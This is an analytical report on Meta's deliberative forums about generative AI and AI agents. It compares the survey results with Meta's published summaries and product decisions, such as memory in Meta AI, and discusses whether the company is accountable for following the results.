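Opinion on human-like chatbots was divided in three of the four countries in 2023, and a year later participants favoured human-like agents. This is weak evidence that the public is warming to human-like AI, because the 2023 and 2024 forums have no country in common and asked about different technology in different words. Nigerians and Turks also started out much more positive about AI than Germans or Americans had, and they might have given human-like chatbots high ratings in 2023 too.

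The United States offers a better comparison, because the lab asked Americans about AI's impact on their lives in both 2023 and 2025. Before deliberating, 49.8% thought the impact was positive in 2023 and 38.2% did in 2025. A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance alone, but these were different people, and the kind of person who volunteers to spend hours discussing AI may have changed in two years. (The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab attributes the 2025 figures to the wearables forum in one place and to the industry-wide forum in another. It also puts the fall between the two post-deliberation scores, 54.4% and 47.2%, at 9.7 points, when it is 7.2.)

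Across the forums, participants repeatedly wanted control over their personal data and openness about what the AI was doing. In 2023, they preferred chatbots that asked permission before using their online activity. In 2024, they wanted to choose what agents remember, and in 2025 they wanted agents to ask about their culture instead of inferring it. After deliberation in the wearables forum, 85.5% of American participants wanted AI glasses to record only when the wearer tells them to, up from 72.5%, while 16% supported glasses that decide on their own when to record.

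People in nine countries across the three AI forums expressed some version of this preference, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one sample or question. But the preference is easy to express, because people rating a proposal don't have to put up with the extra notices and settings. The Collective Intelligence Project's question was tougher because it included a drawback, slower performance, and around eight in ten people still chose to have the agent ask. This is probably the best evidence that people want control even when it is inconvenient, though the survey involved no deliberation.

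### An agent that orders dinner

Suppose someone asks an agent to order dinner for six and pay for it. The participants' conditions would affect almost every step.

The agent could use a saved card and address only if the user had chosen to let it remember them, and the user could delete them later. It would ask about the budget and about what the guests eat. It would not assume from the user's language or neighbourhood that they are vegetarian, or that the user does or doesn't tip. If it had to message the restaurant, it would identify itself as an AI. (The 2025 finding is about people knowing when they are dealing with an agent, and there is no obvious reason why restaurant staff should be an exception.)

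Before paying, the agent would show the user the restaurant, the dishes, the delivery address, the card and the total, perhaps $140, and place the order only after the user approved. If the restaurant then raised the price to $165, the agent should presumably ask again, because the user approved a different purchase. If the agent ordered for the wrong day, the user would want a way to correct the mistake. Three quarters of respondents to the Collective Intelligence Project's survey thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes by AI were very important.

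Participants were glad to hand over repetitive tasks but cautious about financial ones, and a regular payment, such as a $60 monthly phone bill, is both. It is unclear from the published findings whether one approval could reasonably cover every future bill of $60 or less, or whether the agent would have to ask each month.

More requests for approval would not necessarily please people either. In the wearables forum, only 46% of Americans supported glasses that work out what to record and then interrupt the wearer for permission, far fewer than wanted to start each recording themselves. This might be a reason for payment agents to act within limits the user has set, such as a monthly maximum and a list of approved companies, and to ask only when a payment falls outside them.

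## What has Meta done with the results?

Meta says that the 2023 forum influenced how its products notify users, what its chatbots remember and how its agents behave by default. It describes these effects only in general terms and names no product decision that came out of the 2024 or 2025 forum. Most of its early promises were easy to keep because they were modest.

### What Meta promised

When Meta launched the forums in November 2022, Harris called them "a new method for making decisions". The June 2023 announcement of the first AI forum promised less. In it, Clegg explained that companies like Meta give their models "values" for evaluating their own outputs, and that these values should reflect viewpoints from across society. But he made a firm commitment only to publish the findings, and said that the principles participants favoured "could then help inform our systems".

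Democracy Technologies reports that Meta did not agree in advance how it would follow up on the 2023 forum. Governments that run such events usually do, even if they only agree to "consider" the outcome. In April 2024, Broxmeyer wrote that Meta's teams had been reviewing the findings "as they can help plan for future work", and mentioned no resulting decision.

A year later, after what Stanford CDDRL describes as feedback from stakeholders, Meta and the Deliberative Democracy Lab made more specific promises.

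| Date | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Publish the findings | Stanford published them in April 2024 |
| April 2024 | Hold a similar forum in other regions | Meta held one in five more countries in October 2024 |
| April 2025 | Disclose how Meta uses the results | Meta lists uses of the 2023 forum but none of the 2024 or 2025 forum |
| April 2025 | Call past participants to tell them about the findings and Meta's response | Meta's forum pages mention no calls |
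| April 2025 | Support independent researchers and hold an academic conference that year | Researchers have used the data, but Meta's forum pages mention no conference |

The lab was to host the calls and may have done so without publicizing them. They would have been worthwhile, because some people at the 2023 forum were unsure why Meta was consulting them.

It is also hard to judge whether Meta kept its promise about research. Goyal and colleagues reanalysed data from the metaverse and 2023 forums, but their team includes a developer of Stanford's deliberation platform, so this isn't quite the independent evaluation Meta described. Hewitt and colleagues used the American results to test chatbots, not to evaluate the forum. Other researchers wrote conference abstracts about individual countries in the 2024 forum. Meta doesn't say on its forum pages whether it supported any of this work.

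In June 2026, Meta was still promising to "periodically update the impact" of each forum on its decisions, but it had not yet reported any impact for two of the three AI forums.

### The influence Meta claims

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, gives the fullest account. Participants' wish for transparency and control "has guided features" that disclose AI activity, "such as user notifications". Their views on past conversations informed the company's strategy on chatbot memory. The forum also helped a team of designers and product experts decide that AI agents should default to "a more neutral user experience".

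The claim about the neutral default is the most specific, because it describes a decision and roughly who made it. It also fits participants' preference for chatbots that are inoffensive and predictable by default. But Meta doesn't say which agents it means, when it made the decision or what the less neutral alternative was. Someone using a Meta agent today couldn't tell whether its default is the one the forum influenced.

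Meta also says that participants stressed the importance of considering vulnerable users. None of the proposals in Chang and colleagues' published results were about them. The point presumably came up in the discussions, so it is hard to know how many participants agreed with it.

Meta's claim about its metaverse forum is more specific than any of the claims about the 2023 forum. Meta says the metaverse forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer "mute assist" to people who build virtual worlds on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform. Mute assist automatically detects speech in public worlds. Because Meta names the feature and the product, an outsider could look up when mute assist launched and compare the feature with what participants had said.

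Even this example has gaps. Meta's page on the metaverse forum doesn't mention mute assist, and describes the forum as a pilot "to establish proof of concept". According to the page, the forum focused on closed virtual spaces, whereas mute assist works in public ones. Participants' views on harassment could easily apply to both, but Meta doesn't explain how a forum on closed spaces led to a feature for public ones.

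On its page about the 2024 forum, Meta lists findings and calls them "a helpful perspective". On its page about the 2025 industry-wide forum, Meta also lists findings and hopes the event can be a blueprint for more collaboration between companies. Meta doesn't name a resulting product decision on either page. It last updated both in March 2026, when the 2025 forum was four months old, so it may have been too early to name one. That excuse is weaker for the 2024 forum, which was 17 months old.

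Meta says it designed the 2023 forum to give direction "at the foundational level", so that it could return to the results over time and apply them to many products. This is reasonable up to a point, since a preference for being asked permission should outlast any particular feature. But such broad influence is almost impossible to check, because Meta could credit the forum with any feature that notifies users, including those it would have built anyway. The results are also often more specific than "foundational" suggests. BIT, which worked on the forum, says these events produce "concrete and actionable recommendations".

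Meta's *Human rights report* for 2025 is less specific about the forums' influence than about that of the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up in 2020 to review its content decisions. The board issues binding rulings on individual cases and non-binding recommendations on policy. The report describes how, in response to one recommendation, Meta began giving users more detailed notice when it restricts their content after a government reports it as illegal. In its passage on responsible AI, the report says that consultations including the forums "informed" the company's work, but it gives no example.

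### Checking Meta's summaries

Meta's summaries mostly get the direction of the results right, though they contain some important errors. Broxmeyer reported a 20.5% change in participants' perspectives, but that figure measured a gain in knowledge among Germans. The largest shift of opinion on a proposal was less favorable to the industry. The share of Americans who opposed chatbots using past conversations without telling users rose from 35.7% to 51.8%.

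Broxmeyer also wrote that opinions often moved "toward consensus". This claim is better supported, since Goyal and colleagues found that participants' ratings converged more than the control group's.

The claim about chatbot memory is more misleading. Broxmeyer reported that most participants supported chatbots using past conversations if users are informed, which is true, and that agreement "rose as a result of the deliberations", which is mostly false:

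| Past conversations, user informed | Participants in favour | Change in participants' average rating | Change in controls' average rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 78.0% → 77.6% | −0.12 | −0.17 | +0.05 |
| Germany | 77.0% → 74.4% | −0.25 | +0.14 | −0.39 |
| Spain | 73.1% → 84.4% | +0.49 | −0.40 | +0.90 |
| United States | 67.2% → 74.5% | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

Support fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. In the United States, more participants ended up in favour, but their average rating rose no more than that of the control group, which did not deliberate. Spain was the only country with a significant difference between participants and the control group, and nearly half of that difference came from a fall in support in the control group.

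Broxmeyer's claim would have been accurate for the proposal that combined notice with the ability to view and delete chat history. Support for that proposal rose in all four countries, but Broxmeyer credited deliberation with increasing support for notice alone.

Meta's 2026 page on the 2023 forum has a milder version of the same problem. It reports "an overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations "as long as users are made aware", but doesn't mention deletion. A large majority in every country agreed, though about one in four Germans did not.

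The mistakes don't all favour Meta. Stanford CDDRL wrote that participants in the 2024 forum supported agents remembering their conversations "especially if" there was transparency and user control. Meta's page has "as long as" instead, which makes that support conditional on transparency and control. Stanford's wording is closer to the Nigerian results, where 83% accepted memory by default.

Meta's broader reading of the 2024 forum is more questionable. Meta concludes that the public in these countries "supports a vision for personalized AI", and then looks ahead to "personal superintelligence". But one of the forum's two guiding questions was *how* agents should provide personalised experiences, which assumes that they will. Liking an agent that remembers your preferences also doesn't imply support for a company's plans for superintelligence.

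### Meta AI and the family weekend

In January 2025, Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* announced that the Meta AI assistant would personalise its answers using details from earlier chats and people's activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta introduced this in the United States and Canada, so the forum's American results from 2023 are the most relevant comparison. Any match between those results and the product would be weak evidence that the forum influenced it, because ChatGPT and Google's Gemini already remembered details about their users.

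In Meta's example, a user asks for something fun to do with the family at the weekend. Meta AI might suggest tickets to a local country music show and a table for brunch, based on its memory that the user has a partner and two young children, the home location on their Facebook profile, and the country music videos the user has been watching.

The family details come from earlier chats. In 2023, 75% of Americans supported using past conversations if the user was informed, and 78% if the user could also view and delete the history. Meta lets users delete the assistant's memories at any time, which largely meets that condition, but perhaps not fully. The proposal was about the chat history itself, and deleting the fact that someone has two children may not delete the conversation in which it came up.

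Users can tell Meta AI to remember something, but it can also store details without being asked. For example, if a user turns down an omelette because they are vegan, it can store that they are vegan. Participants in the 2024 forum wanted to choose what agents remember, though many also accepted memory by default.

The case is different for the location and the videos, because only 43% of Americans supported using people's online activity to personalise a chatbot, against 71% if the user gave permission. *Meta AI Expands ‘Memory’ to Personalize Chatbot Recommendations* (Shapiro, 2025) quotes Emil Vazquez, a Meta spokesperson: "We don't offer an opt-out for these features at this time." The article is a secondary account written with help from ChatGPT, so it is not ideal evidence. But it is consistent with Meta's announcement, which explains that people can delete memories and mentions no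 way to turn the personalisation off.

At launch, therefore, the product appears not to have met the participants' condition. Meta could reply that people agree to such uses of their data when they accept its terms, and the 2023 proposal did not define "permission". But it seems unlikely that many participants had this kind of agreement in mind, because permission means little if people can't refuse to give it.

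Slightly more Americans favoured using online activity even without permission (43%) than opposed it (38%). Meta ignored a condition that would have made the feature much more popular, but it didn't launch something that most American participants had rejected. The same launch would have been harder to defend in Germany, where half of participants were opposed.

Vazquez also said that "the best experiences are personalized". Many participants would have agreed, but they also wanted standardised responses, which an option to turn off personalisation would have allowed.

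Another Meta product comes closer to what the 2023 participants wanted from technology companies, which Chang and colleagues summarise as putting privacy and data security first and being open about how they use data. Private Processing, which Meta developed in 2025, is an optional system that lets people on WhatsApp ask Meta AI to summarise their messages or help them write. According to Meta's *Human rights report*, it processes messages in a secure cloud environment where not even Meta can read them, and doesn't store them afterwards. Meta's forum pages don't mention Private Processing, so there is no reason to credit the forums with it.

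The *Human rights report* also describes new parental controls on teenagers' use of Meta's AI, and protections for teenagers who ask it about suicide or eating disorders. These measures fit the concern for vulnerable users that Meta attributes to the 2023 forum, but all the participants in that forum were adults and none of its proposals were about teenagers.

### Who sets the questions, and must Meta answer?

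Meta's *Governance Innovation* overstates users' influence when it says that the forums "place more control in the hands of users". Meta chose the 2023 topics with Stanford, and it is free to use or ignore the answers.

Control over the questions matters even if everyone answers them freely. Canning Malkin, an independent researcher and founding member of the Global Citizens' Assembly Network, told Democracy Technologies that governments are rarely neutral about deliberation and that they put "a ceiling" on what people can discuss before anyone has selected the participants or experts. Malkin was talking about public bodies, but the point applies at least as much to a company asking about its own products.

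Where the 2023 proposals on personal data describe a chatbot using someone's data, the stated purpose is "to offer the best user experience" or "to help personalize their interactions". None of the proposals mentions advertising. The 75% of Americans who approved of chatbot memory were therefore approving of its use for better answers. An organiser with no stake in the answer might well have asked whether they would also let a company use the same conversations to choose which adverts to show them. Without that question, nobody knows how many would have agreed.

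Meta's published criteria for choosing topics are sensible. A topic should be significant and difficult, and it should affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". Such topics make for richer discussion than minor design details would. But the criteria also make it unlikely that a forum will consider whether Meta should launch a particular feature, the kind of question on which outsiders could most easily see whether the company had listened.

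There are decent reasons not to make the results binding. The samples are small and partly self-selected, some of the answers conflict, and governments don't usually bind themselves to follow deliberations either. But Democracy Technologies points out that the public can put political pressure on a government that ignores the outcome, while companies are not accountable in the same way. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, called this "a fair question" and insisted that "the commitment is very real".

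Democracy Technologies suggests that Meta could commit in advance to a specific kind of response. The Oversight Board shows why this would help. In 2023, critics attacked Meta for not following the board's recommendation to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, who had posted videos threatening opponents. The recommendation wasn't binding, but it was clear that Meta had not followed it. A Deliberative Poll produces ratings rather than recommendations, so Meta can choose not to act on a finding without having to reject it. If Meta had been required to publish a response to each major finding, it would have had to explain in January 2025 why Meta AI had no opt-out when 71% of Americans had supported using online activity with permission.

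The best argument in the forums' favour is that Stanford publishes the results, whereas much of companies' user research is never seen by outsiders. Chang and colleagues released the figures for every proposal, including the control group's, without which nobody could catch the errors in Meta's summary. They also published findings that a company might prefer to keep quiet, such as the strong support for keeping chatbots out of romance. The lab isn't fully independent of Meta, which sponsors the forums and announces changes to the programme jointly with it. Stanford also can't make Meta reveal what it did in response to participants' views.

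Ovadya (2023), an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also saw promise in the approach. In the WIRED article *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI*, Ovadya called the metaverse forum "ambitious" and connected Meta's plans for AI with a surge of interest in governing it democratically. Ovadya also put the word "democratic" in quotation marks and remarked that Meta had announced the results "quietly".

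One criticism comes from inside the partnership. Alice Siu is the associate director of Stanford's lab and the corresponding author of its report on the 2023 forum. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) defends the forums as a way for companies to discover what their own teams miss, but writes that recent press reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines are a reminder that small groups often set the rules "behind closed doors". Siu concludes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create incentives for companies to deliberate with the public. Siu runs deliberations for a living and so has an interest in there being more of them, but also had good reason to present the existing ones as a success.
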